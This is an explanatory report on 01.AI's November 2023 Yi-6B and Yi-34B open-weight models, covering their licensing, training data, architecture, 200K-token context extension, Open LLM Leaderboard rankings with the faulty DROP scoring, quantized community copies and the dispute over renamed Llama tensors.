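# Yi-34B and Yi-6B: 01.AI's open-weight release of November 2023 and its leaderboard rankings

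## What 01.AI released and how the models were built

Yi-6B and Yi-34B are language models for English and Chinese that 01.AI, a start-up in Beijing, released in November 2023. The company's founder and chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, is a computer scientist who held senior posts at Apple, Microsoft and Google and also runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. He began assembling the team in March 2023, and the company started operations that June.

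Yi-6B and Yi-34B are language models, which predict how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their behaviour depends on their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yi-6B has about 6 billion parameters and Yi-34B about 34 billion. A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base or pretrained model. It can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. A chat model is a base model trained further on example conversations so that it answers users.

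01.AI published the models' weights, the files that hold the trained parameters, so anyone could download the models, run them and train them further. It did not release the training data, so "open weights" describes the release more accurately than the company's own term, "open source".

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. For the first Yi models it was 4,096, or about 3,000 English words. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. MMLU, the most important one in this report, is a multiple-choice test in English that covers 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Testers usually run it "5-shot", giving the model five solved examples first. 01.AI reported 76.3% for Yi-34B and 63.2% for Yi-6B, against 69.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight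 model.

### The release and its licence

01.AI released the two base models on 2 November 2023, according to the news log in its code repository, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*. The public announcement followed on 5–6 November. Lee told Bloomberg that a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit had valued the company at more than $1 billion, in an interview the South China Morning Post ran as *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*. By then Yi-34B also ranked first among pretrained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking.

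01.AI released versions with a 200,000-token context window, Yi-6B-200K and Yi-34B-200K, on 5 or 6 November (it has published both dates). Chat models in both sizes followed on 23 November.

Under the first licence, the models were free for both research and commercial use, but companies had to apply to 01.AI and get permission before using them commercially. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported that the models came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use without permission, and called the application form "a bit puzzling". The error probably arose because 01.AI put its source code under Apache 2.0 in November 2023, while the weights had a separate licence.

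01.AI soon changed the application process. One applicant, who had heard nothing after a week, asked why in a Hugging Face thread (doffery, in *How long does it take to approve the license application for commercial*). Richard Lin, 01.AI's head of open source, replied that the company had now approved the applications, and that under a coming agreement a completed form would count as permission. He said 01.AI wanted to know who was using Yi commercially and for what, but conceded that the usual definition of open source doesn't require users to report this. A developer answered that the requirement would keep many people away.

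The revised terms date from 23 November 2023. The *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023) granted a free but revocable licence and prohibited military use. Commercial users received their licence as soon as they submitted the *Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023). They agreed not to use Yi to build competing products substantially similar to it. They also had to write to 01.AI every two years to say that they wished to continue, or they would lose the licence.

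01.AI did not license the weights under Apache 2.0 until 2024, at least six months after it released Yi-34B. It replaced the licence file some time after 13 May, when it announced the successor series, Yi-1.5. By 25 June, one of its employees was asking developers to relabel models derived from Yi (Chen-01AI (2024), in *Update README.md with license information*). The same employee told another developer that the new licence allowed "more free and flexible use" (Chen-01AI, in *license update*).

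### The training data

01.AI explained how it had built the models in March 2024, in a technical report by Young, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), *Yi*. They had taken a standard design and put most of their effort into the text, on the view that 3 trillion well-cleaned tokens would serve better than 10 trillion with little filtering. The cleaning went in this order:

1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used an existing tool, CCNet, to identify each page's language and score its perplexity, a measure of how badly a simple language model predicts the text.
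2. Rule-based filters removed pages with blocklisted addresses or words, garbled text, too many symbols, broken lines or heavy repetition. The team also anonymized personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers.
3. Trained scorers handled what rules miss. One discarded pages with perplexity far above average, another favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, a third caught pages made of disconnected sentences, and a fourth removed violence, pornography and political propaganda. Chinese pages needed this most, because more of them carried pornography and gambling.
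4. The team grouped pages by meaning, labelled the groups for quality and dropped the poor ones.
5. Deduplication came next. A method called MinHash compares short fingerprints of documents to find near-copies, and exact matching then finds passages that recur within or across documents.
6. A topic model sorted the remaining web pages into kinds such as news, advertising and reference material, and the team kept fewer of the less useful ones, mostly advertisements.

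The cleaned text, together with text from other sources, came to 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, running up to June 2023. Young and colleagues credit Yi's scores mainly to this cleaning. They may be right, but they report no run that trained the same model on less filtered text. Their evidence is that Yi-34B outscored another developer's model, Falcon-180B, which is more than five times its size and which they presume was trained on worse data. They also don't describe any step for removing benchmark questions from the training data.

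The team limited the mathematics and code in the training mixture, reasoning that later training could add those skills, and this choice shows in the scores. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Yi-34B solved 23.2% of the problems and the 70B Llama 2 solved 31.7%, although Yi-34B scored higher on MMLU.

01.AI split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbours until the vocabulary is full, at 64,000 tokens for Yi. Numbers are always split into single digits, which is meant to help with arithmetic, and rare characters fall back to raw bytes. The vocabulary suits Chinese well. *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from Chinese novels, reports that one set of passages averaged 15,721 tokens with Yi's vocabulary and 19,097 with Llama 3's, so a context window of the same size holds more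 Chinese text in Yi.

### Architecture, and why 34 billion parameters

Both models are Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models of the period. A Transformer passes every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more weight attention gives that earlier token's value. Several attention heads do this in parallel.

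| | Yi-6B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 60 |
| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Query heads | 32 | 56 |
| Key-value heads | 4 | 8 |
| Window in pretraining (tokens) | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The models have fewer key-value heads than query heads because 01.AI used grouped-query attention, in which a group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. Each group has eight query heads in Yi-6B and seven in Yi-34B. Sharing saves memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of every earlier token. From the figures above, Yi-34B needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision, or some 49 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens. Without sharing, it would need seven times as much. Meta had used the technique only in the largest Llama 2, but Young and colleagues saw no loss in performance when they applied it to their 6B model as well.

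The code closely follows that of Meta's Llama, which soon caused a dispute. The research group EleutherAI pointed out, however, that 01.AI trained the models on its own data.

01.AI chose 34 billion parameters because it wanted a model that could reason fairly well and still run on consumer hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 68 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces that to about 17 gigabytes at 4 bits, while a 70-billion-parameter model would still need 35 gigabytes. 01.AI's repository lists a minimum of 20 gigabytes for the 4-bit chat model, which fits on the card, but serving sixteen requests at once takes 30 gigabytes.

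Quantization lowered benchmark scores slightly. Young and colleagues put the loss on MMLU at under 1%, but in their own results the 34B chat model fell from 73.5 to 72.4 with five examples in the prompt and from 67.6 to 65.8 with none. Scores on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, fell by two to three points.

01.AI made up for the smaller size by training for longer. DeepMind's earlier research on its Chinchilla model had estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. Young and colleagues put the best amount for a model like theirs at around 1 trillion tokens and used about 3 trillion. In that sense they overtrained it, since a larger model trained on fewer tokens with the same computing power should have performed somewhat better. But the Chinchilla calculation covers only the compute used in training. The compute needed to run a model is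 proportional to its parameters, so a 34B model needs about half as much as a 70B one for every token it reads or writes. Yi-34B was trained on roughly 90 tokens per parameter and Yi-6B, which had the same data, on more than 500. Young and colleagues believe the models could have learned still more from training beyond 3.1 trillion tokens.

01.AI made the chat models by further training the base models on fewer than 10,000 example dialogues, which its engineers wrote and repeatedly revised. This training lasted only 300 steps of 64 examples each. In early experiments, a small hand-made set had given better results than several hundred thousand dialogues from public collections.

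### Stretching the window to 200,000 tokens

The extension began with how the model represents word order. Attention alone does not account for order, so Yi, like Llama, uses rotary position embedding. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair number *i*, counting from zero, turns by *b*^(−2*i*/*d*) radians per token, where *d* is the width of the head (128 in both models) and *b* is a constant called the base frequency. The rotations affect the attention score between a query and a key only through the difference between their angles, which encodes the distance between the two tokens.

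With the customary base of 10,000, the slowest pair completes a full rotation after about 54,000 tokens, well short of 200,000. A higher base slows the rotation. A log in 01.AI's repository shows the 6B chat model running with a base of 5 million, at which the slowest pair needs about 25 million tokens for one rotation. The ordinary models therefore already had room for longer contexts, and 01.AI advertised that users could extend their context to 32,000 tokens without more training.

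The second decision was to keep full attention. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of a text's length, so a text of 200,000 tokens needs roughly 2,400 times as many as one of 4,096. Many long-context designs therefore compare each token only with its neighbours or with a sample of earlier text. 01.AI still compared each token with all earlier text, and spread each long text over several processors during training.

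01.AI then did a short round of further pretraining on a mixture of the original data, extra long documents (mostly books) and synthetic exercises, in which the model got several documents and a question and had to recite the relevant paragraph before answering. It is unclear how much text was used. Young and colleagues give 10 billion tokens in one place and 5 billion in another, where they also report 100 steps with a batch size of 4 million tokens, which comes to only 0.4 billion. The 10 and 5 billion figures may belong to different rounds, since 01.AI mentions the 5 billion in its news log in connection with a March 2024 update. Even 10 billion tokens is about 0.3% of the amount used in the original training.

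Young and colleagues observed that 1–2 billion tokens of extra training were enough to lower prediction error across the whole range up to 200,000 tokens. They conclude that the base model could already handle long texts and that the extra training merely brought out that ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most words in a book can be predicted from the text on the same page.

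Extending the context window only slightly reduced performance on short tasks. In the technical report, MMLU falls from 76.32 to 75.56 for the 34B model and from 63.24 to 61.73 for the 6B. In November 2023, 01.AI had published slightly higher scores for the long versions, 76.1 and 64.0. The second is above the ordinary Yi-6B's score, so differences of about a point are weak evidence of any change. MMLU questions are also short, so a good score doesn't show whether the long window works.

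### How much of the window is usable

01.AI's own evidence for Yi-34B-200K's long-context ability is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model for it, then repeats this with the needle at different depths in texts of different lengths. According to 01.AI's news log, the model scored 89.3% in its first four months and 99.8% after the update of 7 March 2024.

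Even the later score shows only a modest skill, because a model can find one odd sentence without understanding the rest of the text. Young and colleagues themselves call this level of retrieval "relatively easy" for long-context models. The further training had also included practice in finding and reciting a paragraph, which is similar to the test.

Summarizing a novel is harder, since the relevant material lies all over the text. Wei and colleagues took 695 passages from Chinese novels at four lengths, had a team of 23 annotators write reference summaries with some help from language models, and scored each model's summary by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with the reference. These are some of their results:

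| Model | 16k tokens | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-200K | 12.1 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Yi-6B-200K | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Yi-6B (4K window) | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 14.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 18.2 | 16.3 | 14.4 | 12.7 |
| Moonshot-v1-128k | 22.4 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 15.2 |

With the extension, Yi-6B-200K performed well up to 64,000 tokens, far beyond the length at which the ordinary Yi-6B failed, but its score fell by more than half between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its results also depended on whether the instruction came before or after the novel, which hardly mattered for the 34B version.

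Yi-34B-200K is steadier, losing 17% of its score from the shortest texts to the longest, while Moonshot-v1, a commercial model and the best in the test, loses 32%. But Yi-34B-200K starts from a low score, partly because it is a base model with no training in following instructions. The fairer comparison is with two newer Chinese base models, Qwen2-72B and InternLM2.5-20B. Yi-34B-200K nearly catches up with Qwen2-72B at 128,000 tokens but trails InternLM2.5-20B at every length. ROUGE-L is also a rough measure, and Wei and colleagues warn that it often disagrees with human readers' preferences.

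Their longest passages are about 133,000 tokens, so they don't cover the last third of the advertised window. Using the full window also takes far more memory than a gaming card has. 01.AI's repository lists 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for Yi-34B-200K, or four data-centre cards of 80 gigabytes each, and 50 gigabytes for Yi-6B-200K.

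## How Yi-34B reached first place on the leaderboards

Yi-34B became known for the ranking its ordinary base model earned on four English multiple-choice tests. The questions were short, so the model's long context window played no part. In *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI claims first place as of November 2023 on both Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard claim covers only "pre-trained" models; other models ranked higher on the full list.

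### How Hugging Face scored the models

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, tested every model on its leaderboard itself. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the company ran EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness on idle machines in its own computing cluster and put the results in a public dataset. Developers therefore couldn't supply their own scores, and outsiders could check the results. In *Cannot reproduce some MMLU task results of tiiuae/falcon-180B*, the user cody-bosonai reported getting 25% on high-school US history, where Hugging Face had published 89%, then traced the gap to a tokenizer fault on their own side.

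*Reflection-Tuning* (2023), a paper from October, still describes a leaderboard of four tests. Their set-up, as *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) gives it, was as follows:

- ARC (25-shot) consists of grade-school science questions.
- HellaSwag (10-shot) is a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. People get about 95% right.
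- MMLU (5-shot) is the knowledge test in 57 subjects.
- TruthfulQA (0-shot) measures how readily a model repeats falsehoods that are common online. Despite the label, the harness puts six example questions with answers in front of each question.

The test harness scores a model on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, without having it write anything. For an MMLU question, the harness gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then compares the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D. The most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer, even if some other word was more probable.

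Where the options are whole sentences, the harness can compute the probability of each full answer instead. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each given the question *q* and the tokens before it:

log P(answer) = log p(*t*₁ | *q*) + log p(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log p(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so long answers tend to get lower totals, and testers often divide by the answer's length to correct for this. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) points out that scoring answers by their probabilities makes results easier to reproduce but may not reflect how people use the models, which is mostly to write text.

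Small changes in scoring method can change a model's score a lot. Earlier in 2023, the harness scored MMLU by the full text of each answer and gave LLaMA-65B, from Meta's first Llama series, 48.8%. The original program by MMLU's creators, which compares the four answer letters, gave it 63.6%. The ranking changed too. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by about four points with the harness but lost to it by about eight with the original program. Volunteers then rewrote the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began re-running every model. The fix seems to have worked for Yi-34B, since Hugging Face measured 76.35 on MMLU and 01.AI had reported 76.3.

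### First among pretrained models

To reach first place, Yi-34B had to beat Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) announced on 6 September that Falcon-180B had taken first place among pretrained models. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023) gave its average score as 68.74, ahead of Llama 2 70B at 67.35.

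Hugging Face tested Yi-34B on the day 01.AI released it. Hugging Face's *details_01-ai__Yi-34B* (2023) lists two runs on 2 November, ten minutes apart, and a third on 8 November. The leaderboard's automatic account, leaderboard-pr-bot, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, later posted the scores. The four for the original tests presumably come from 2 November, because the run of 8 November covered only tests that Hugging Face added afterwards. Their average is

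(64.59 + 85.69 + 76.35 + 56.23) / 4 = 70.7.

Yi-34B was two points ahead of Falcon-180B and more than three ahead of Llama 2. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), a paper about another model, reproduces the leaderboard's scores for each test. The leaderboard added Winogrande and GSM8K, near the bottom of the table, only after Yi-34B had taken first place.

| Test | Yi-34B | Falcon-180B | Llama 2 70B |
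|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 64.59 | 69.45 | 67.32 |
| HellaSwag | 85.69 | 88.86 | 87.33 |
| MMLU | 76.35 | 70.50 | 69.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.23 | 45.47 | 44.92 |
| **Average of these four** | **70.7** | **68.6** | **67.4** |
| Winogrande | 83.03 | 86.90 | 83.74 |
| GSM8K | 50.64 | 45.94 | 54.06 |
| **Average of all six** | **69.4** | **67.9** | **67.9** |

(Falcon-180B's four-test average is slightly below September's 68.74, perhaps because Hugging Face had re-run a test.)

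Yi-34B trailed both rivals on ARC and HellaSwag. It took first place because it led by about six points on MMLU and about eleven on TruthfulQA. It would still have won without MMLU, but without TruthfulQA, Falcon-180B would have kept first place, averaging 76.3 on the other three tests against 75.5 for Yi-34B.

The ranking is weak evidence that Yi-34B was the better model overall. Its MMLU result is more impressive, because MMLU is a broad test and a six-point lead over a model five times its size is large. TruthfulQA is much narrower, and in 2024 Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* singled it out as one of two tests with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the test questions or close copies of them.

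The full list also included fine-tunes, which are existing models that developers have trained further on new data. Several fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B ranked above Yi-34B. The model card of *FashionGPT 70B V1.1* gives a four-test average of 74.05. The scores that Hugging Face recorded for Platypus2-70B-instruct average 73.1, and those in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* for a fine-tune by the Korean company Upstage average 72.3. Yi-34B was therefore fourth at best among all models. The comparison is not quite fair, since a base model has had none of the extra training, which greatly raises scores on TruthfulQA. The three fine-tunes scored 61 to 65 on that test, while plain Llama 2 scored 45.

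### Three new tests, one of them broken

About a week after Yi-34B's first result, Hugging Face added three tests and re-ran more than 2,000 models on them. Its employee clefourrier (2023) explained in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the four existing tests had measured mostly knowledge and some reasoning. In Winogrande, the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two words, and the wrong word drastically changes the meaning. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. DROP consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and the model has to write the answer itself.

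Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Evaluation run of 01-ai/Yi-34B* (2023) lists the new results: 83.03 on Winogrande, 50.64 on GSM8K and 64.2 on DROP. With these included, Yi-34B averaged 68.68 over seven tests. The standard error on Winogrande is about one point, so the small gap between Yi-34B and Llama 2 on that test is not meaningful.

According to clefourrier, the order of the pretrained models hardly changed. But Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the problem with DROP reported that the overwhelming majority of models, including strong ones, scored below 10 out of 100 on it.

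DROP's main score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that the model produced: F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Hugging Face examined one case in which the correct answer was "10". The model wrote 10, followed by two line breaks and the start of a new passage about a census in 2011.

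1. The scoring program split the text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed stuck together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation and rewrote every number in a standard form. The reference answer became "10.0". The model's "10" stayed as it was, because a piece that also contains the word "Passage" is not a number.
3. Later cleaning separated the two, which left the model with the words "10", "passage", "2011.0", "census" and so on. None of them matched "10.0", so a correct answer scored zero.

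A second fault was that the harness cut off the model's output only at the first full stop. The model had seen three solved examples, each opening with a passage, so after its answer it went on to write another passage. Even if the number had matched, it would have been one of the seven words the harness kept, and F1 would have been 2 × (1/7) / (1/7 + 1), or 0.25. This lowered the scores of good models most, because they imitated the examples closely. The harness also cut answers at the decimal point, so 12.25 became 12. About a tenth of the reference answers were decimals, and none of the five models that Hugging Face and the evaluation company Zeno examined got any of them right.

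Yi-34B was one of those five, but it did well on DROP anyway. Hugging Face doesn't explain why. A model that puts a full stop straight after a whole number would avoid both faults, so Yi-34B may have formatted its answers that way. The faults lowered its rivals' scores and probably didn't inflate its own. Either way, scoring 64.2 instead of 10 on one of seven tests raises the average by (64.2 − 10) / 7 = 7.7 points, nearly four times the margin by which Yi-34B had first passed Falcon-180B.

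When Hugging Face cut the existing answers at the first line break and scored them again, the results agreed well with the other tests. But this couldn't restore the lost decimals, and fixing the problem properly required re-running more than half the examples. Hugging Face removed DROP around the start of December. That left six tests, on which Yi-34B averaged 69.42, ascore that *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey of open models, described as remarkable.

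The fine-tunes show how much these changes mattered:

| Average over | Four tests | Seven tests | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 70.7 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| FashionGPT-70B-V1.1 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| Platypus2-70B-instruct | 73.1 | 66.9 | 69.3 |
| Upstage's Llama-2-70b-instruct | 72.3 | 66.1 | 67.4 |

Yi-34B moved from last to first among these models, then to second, though the models did not change. DROP was one reason. Another was GSM8K, on which the fine-tunes scored 32 to 41 and Yi-34B scored 50.64.

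Among pretrained models, Yi-34B stayed ahead of Llama 2 and Falcon-180B by only a point and a half, and its lead again came from TruthfulQA. On the other five tests, Llama 2 averages 72.5, Falcon-180B 72.3 and Yi-34B 72.1. The long-context version, Yi-34B-200K, overtook the ordinary one with a score of 70.81, entirely because it scored 11 points higher on GSM8K. Alibaba's larger Qwen-72B soon beat them all, with a score of 73.60 according to Kim and colleagues.

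### 01.AI's own results

01.AI published a wider comparison at launch, with tests in English and Chinese. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, GAOKAO draws on China's university entrance exam, and BBH is a set of harder reasoning tasks.

| Test | Yi-34B | Yi-6B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 70B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.3 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 70.4 |
| CMMLU | 83.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
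| C-Eval | 81.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | – | 57.8 |
| GAOKAO | 82.8 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 59.0 |
| BBH | 54.3 | 42.8 | 53.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| Common sense | 80.1 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 77.3 |
| Reading | 76.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Maths and code | 37.1 | 19.8 | 39.8 | 36.8 | 34.0 |

Yi-34B's lead is much larger in Chinese than in English. On the Chinese tests, even Yi-6B beats the two big Western-language models by 13 points or more, as one would expect, since their developers trained them mainly on English and other European languages. Alibaba's Qwen-14B is a fairer comparison, and Yi-34B beats it by 9 to 20 points. In the later technical report, Young and colleagues put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at 69.9 on C-Eval and 71.0 on CMMLU, also below Yi-34B. They don't conclude that Yi-34B was the stronger model in general, since GPT-4 scored 86.7 on BBH.

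01.AI cautioned alongside the table that its own test runs often disagreed with published scores, which it attributed to differences in prompts, answer processing and sampling. It used other developers' reported scores where it could and ran the tests itself where it couldn't, so many rows compare results from different set-ups. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* describes the same problem across the field and adds that most papers don't give the details of their set-up.

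Mathematics and code were the clearest weakness, and 01.AI admitted it. Qwen-14B, less than half the size, scored higher overall. The technical report splits the result by test:

| Test | Yi-34B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.2 | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 14.4 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 23.2 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 41.0 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

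Yi-34B outscores Llama 2 only on GSM8K, and that result depends on who ran the test. Yi-34B scores ten points higher in 01.AI's report, which used eight examples in the prompt, but more than three points lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used five.

The discrepancy is worse on BBH. At launch, 01.AI listed Llama 2 70B at 51.2, three points behind Yi-34B. In the 2024 report, Llama 2 scores 64.9 and Yi-34B still scores 54.3, which puts Yi-34B more than ten points behind. The report doesn't explain the new figure. Most likely, Llama 2 was prompted differently, in which case the two numbers were never comparable. On GAOKAO, Llama 2's score fell from 49.8 to 23.3. The stated set-up changed from no examples to five, but Yi-34B's score stayed at exactly 82.8.

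Mixed scores of this kind can also end up in later rankings. Epoch AI's *Yi-34B* page ranks the model fifth among the 33 that the research group tracked at Yi-34B's release, on an index that combines many benchmarks and includes closed models. But the page lists 72% on BBH and 76% on GSM8K, which match 01.AI's results for the chat model (71.7 and 76.0) and are far above those for the base model (54.3 and 67.2).

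## How developers took up the models, and the dispute over Llama's design

At its original precision Yi-34B takes up 68 gigabytes, so few of the people who read about its ranking could run it at home. Volunteers soon published smaller copies. A Hugging Face user who specialised in quantization, TheBloke, in *Yi 34B - GGUF*, offered twelve versions in the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on an ordinary processor, a graphics card or both. Four of them show the range:

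| Version | File size | Memory needed without a graphics card | TheBloke's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 14.6 GB | 17.1 GB | significant quality loss |
| 4-bit (medium) | 20.7 GB | 23.2 GB | balanced, recommended |
| 5-bit (medium) | 24.3 GB | 26.8 GB | very low loss, recommended |
| 8-bit | 36.5 GB | 39.0 GB | extremely low loss, but too large to recommend |

The 4-bit file is larger than the 17 gigabytes that 4 bits per parameter would take, because it also stores information needed to recover the parameters. The format groups parameters into blocks of 32 and stores each parameter as a whole number *q* from 0 to 15. The program rebuilds the parameter as roughly *s* × *q* + *m*, using the block's scale *s* and minimum *m*. These take 6 bits each, which adds 12/32 = 0.375 bits per parameter. Every eight blocks share another 32 bits of scaling information, which adds 0.125 and brings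 the total to 4.5 bits. The recommended version is slightly larger because it keeps some parameters at higher precision. On a 24-gigabyte gaming card, it leaves about 3 gigabytes for everything else, including the stored keys and values of the text so far.

People with older hardware split the model across several graphics cards. In December 2023, the developer fly-iot ran the 4-bit chat model at 21 words per second on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, five-year-old gaming hardware with 11 gigabytes of memory per card.

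### Fine-tunes and image models

Fine-tunes appeared almost as fast. Eric Hartford, an American developer, trains his Dolphin series of models on data he filters to remove refusals. He had released a Dolphin version of Yi-34B by 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after the base model came out, and a Chinese video the next day advertised it as the "cracked" edition of Kai-Fu Lee's model. Nous Research, a group known for its fine-tunes, released Nous Hermes 2 Yi-34B in December. Nous trained it on about a million examples, mostly written by GPT-4, while 01.AI had used fewer than 10,000 for its own chat model. A developer called JosephusCheung, who also became 01.AI's main critic over licensing, released another fine-tune, CausalLM 34B.

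01.AI released its own vision-language models, Yi-VL-6B and Yi-VL-34B, on 23 January 2024. *Yi*, the company's technical report, describes attaching a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers that the language model can process, and training the combination in stages. The method followed that of LLaVA, an open image-and-text model. LLaVA's developers in turn built the largest version of their next release on Nous Hermes 2 Yi-34B.

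By late May 2024, 01.AI's list of community tutorials, projects and videos had more than 80 entries, mostly in Chinese. This suggests interest among hobbyists, but doesn't show how many people used the models or for what.

### Two renamed tensors

All this reuse depended on tools that developers had written for Llama, and Yi was not fully compatible with them. A weights file is a list of named tensors, or arrays of numbers, and a program that loads the model looks up each tensor by name.

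The mismatch concerned two small tensors in every layer. They belong to normalization, a step that keeps the numbers representing a token within a steady range. If *x*₁ to *x*_*d* are those numbers, the step computes

*y*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ *x*ᵢ / √((*x*₁² + … + *x*_*d*²)/*d* + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The tensor holds the factors *g*₁ to *g*_*d*, which the model learns in training. Llama's code calls the tensor used before attention "input_layernorm" and the one used after it "post_attention_layernorm". 01.AI had called them "ln1" and "ln2". With 60 layers, Yi-34B has 120 such tensors, which together hold about one in 40,000 of its parameters.

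The new names didn't change how the model worked, but a program written to load "input_layernorm" can't properly load a file that has only "ln1". The fix for ExLlamaV2, a program for running quantized models, was a special rule to look for the new names in any file labeled as Yi. As EleutherAI later explained, each such fix is easy, but every developer of a Llama tool would have had to make one.

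To load the original release, users also had to let their software run a program file supplied by 01.AI, which is a security risk. A volunteer, chargoddard, published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy that used Llama's names. Standard Llama code could load this copy without the permission, although the tokenizer still needed it. By 11 November, someone had posted a guide to installing a "Llamafied" copy of the 200K model on a Windows laptop.

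Hartford, posting as ehartford, asked 01.AI in early November to rename two of Yi's tensors to match Llama's. He thanked the team for an "excellent model" and wrote that Yi used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". He wrote that other developers would surely republish the model with Llama's names anyway, so it was better to switch before many people had adopted it. He wanted the change for compatibility and didn't accuse the company of anything.

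One participant complained, "Purely copy and rename some of the tensors.... what a shame". Another answered that there was nothing wrong with Llama's architecture and that "the training is everything".

Richard Lin replied for 01.AI on 14 November, agreeing with Hartford about the names and promising to change them. He explained that the team had renamed several things during training experiments and "kinda dropped the ball" by not changing them back before the release. He apologised, invited Hartford to submit the correction himself, and said 01.AI would review the rest of its code. The developers who had wanted the change seemed satisfied, and one told Lin not to beat himself up over a minor thing.

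On the same day, according to TechNode, 01.AI told Chinese outlets that Yi "draws on public results at the top level of the industry" and that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT. This was true but evasive, since the question was about Llama. A participant in the Hugging Face thread reported widespread criticism in Chinese media that week and said many people believed 01.AI had tried to get around Meta's licence.

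A day later the company told the South China Morning Post that it had made the change to "fully test" the model and never meant to mask its source (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*). Hartford defended 01.AI in the same article, saying that developers routinely take ideas from each other's architectures and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data. An AI entrepreneur in Hangzhou, who asked not to be named, was more critical and compared the missing acknowledgement to a missing citation in a research paper.

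### Did Meta's licence apply?

Adopting Llama's names created a new argument, because JosephusCheung believed it would bring Yi under Meta's licence. The reasoning in the thread went like this:

1. Meta's Llama 2 licence covers more than the weights. Its definition of Llama 2 includes "machine-learning model code" and "inference-enabling code", which is the code needed to run the model.
2. If 01.AI officially released Yi in Llama's format, people would run it with Llama's code.
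3. The licence forbids using Llama materials to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives.
4. Yi would therefore either break the licence or count as a derivative of Llama. As a derivative, it would have to carry Meta's terms, including the rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. 01.AI also couldn't claim to own other people's modified versions, because Meta's licence gives developers ownership of the changes they make.

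JosephusCheung openly favoured the last result, which would have given the makers of fine-tunes more rights than 01.AI's licence did.

The first reply was that Meta's licence applies to the trained weights and not to a published architecture. One participant noted that many programs copy the interface of OpenAI's service without coming under OpenAI's terms. The comparison is reasonable for the design, but it doesn't address the use of Meta's code, which the licence explicitly names.

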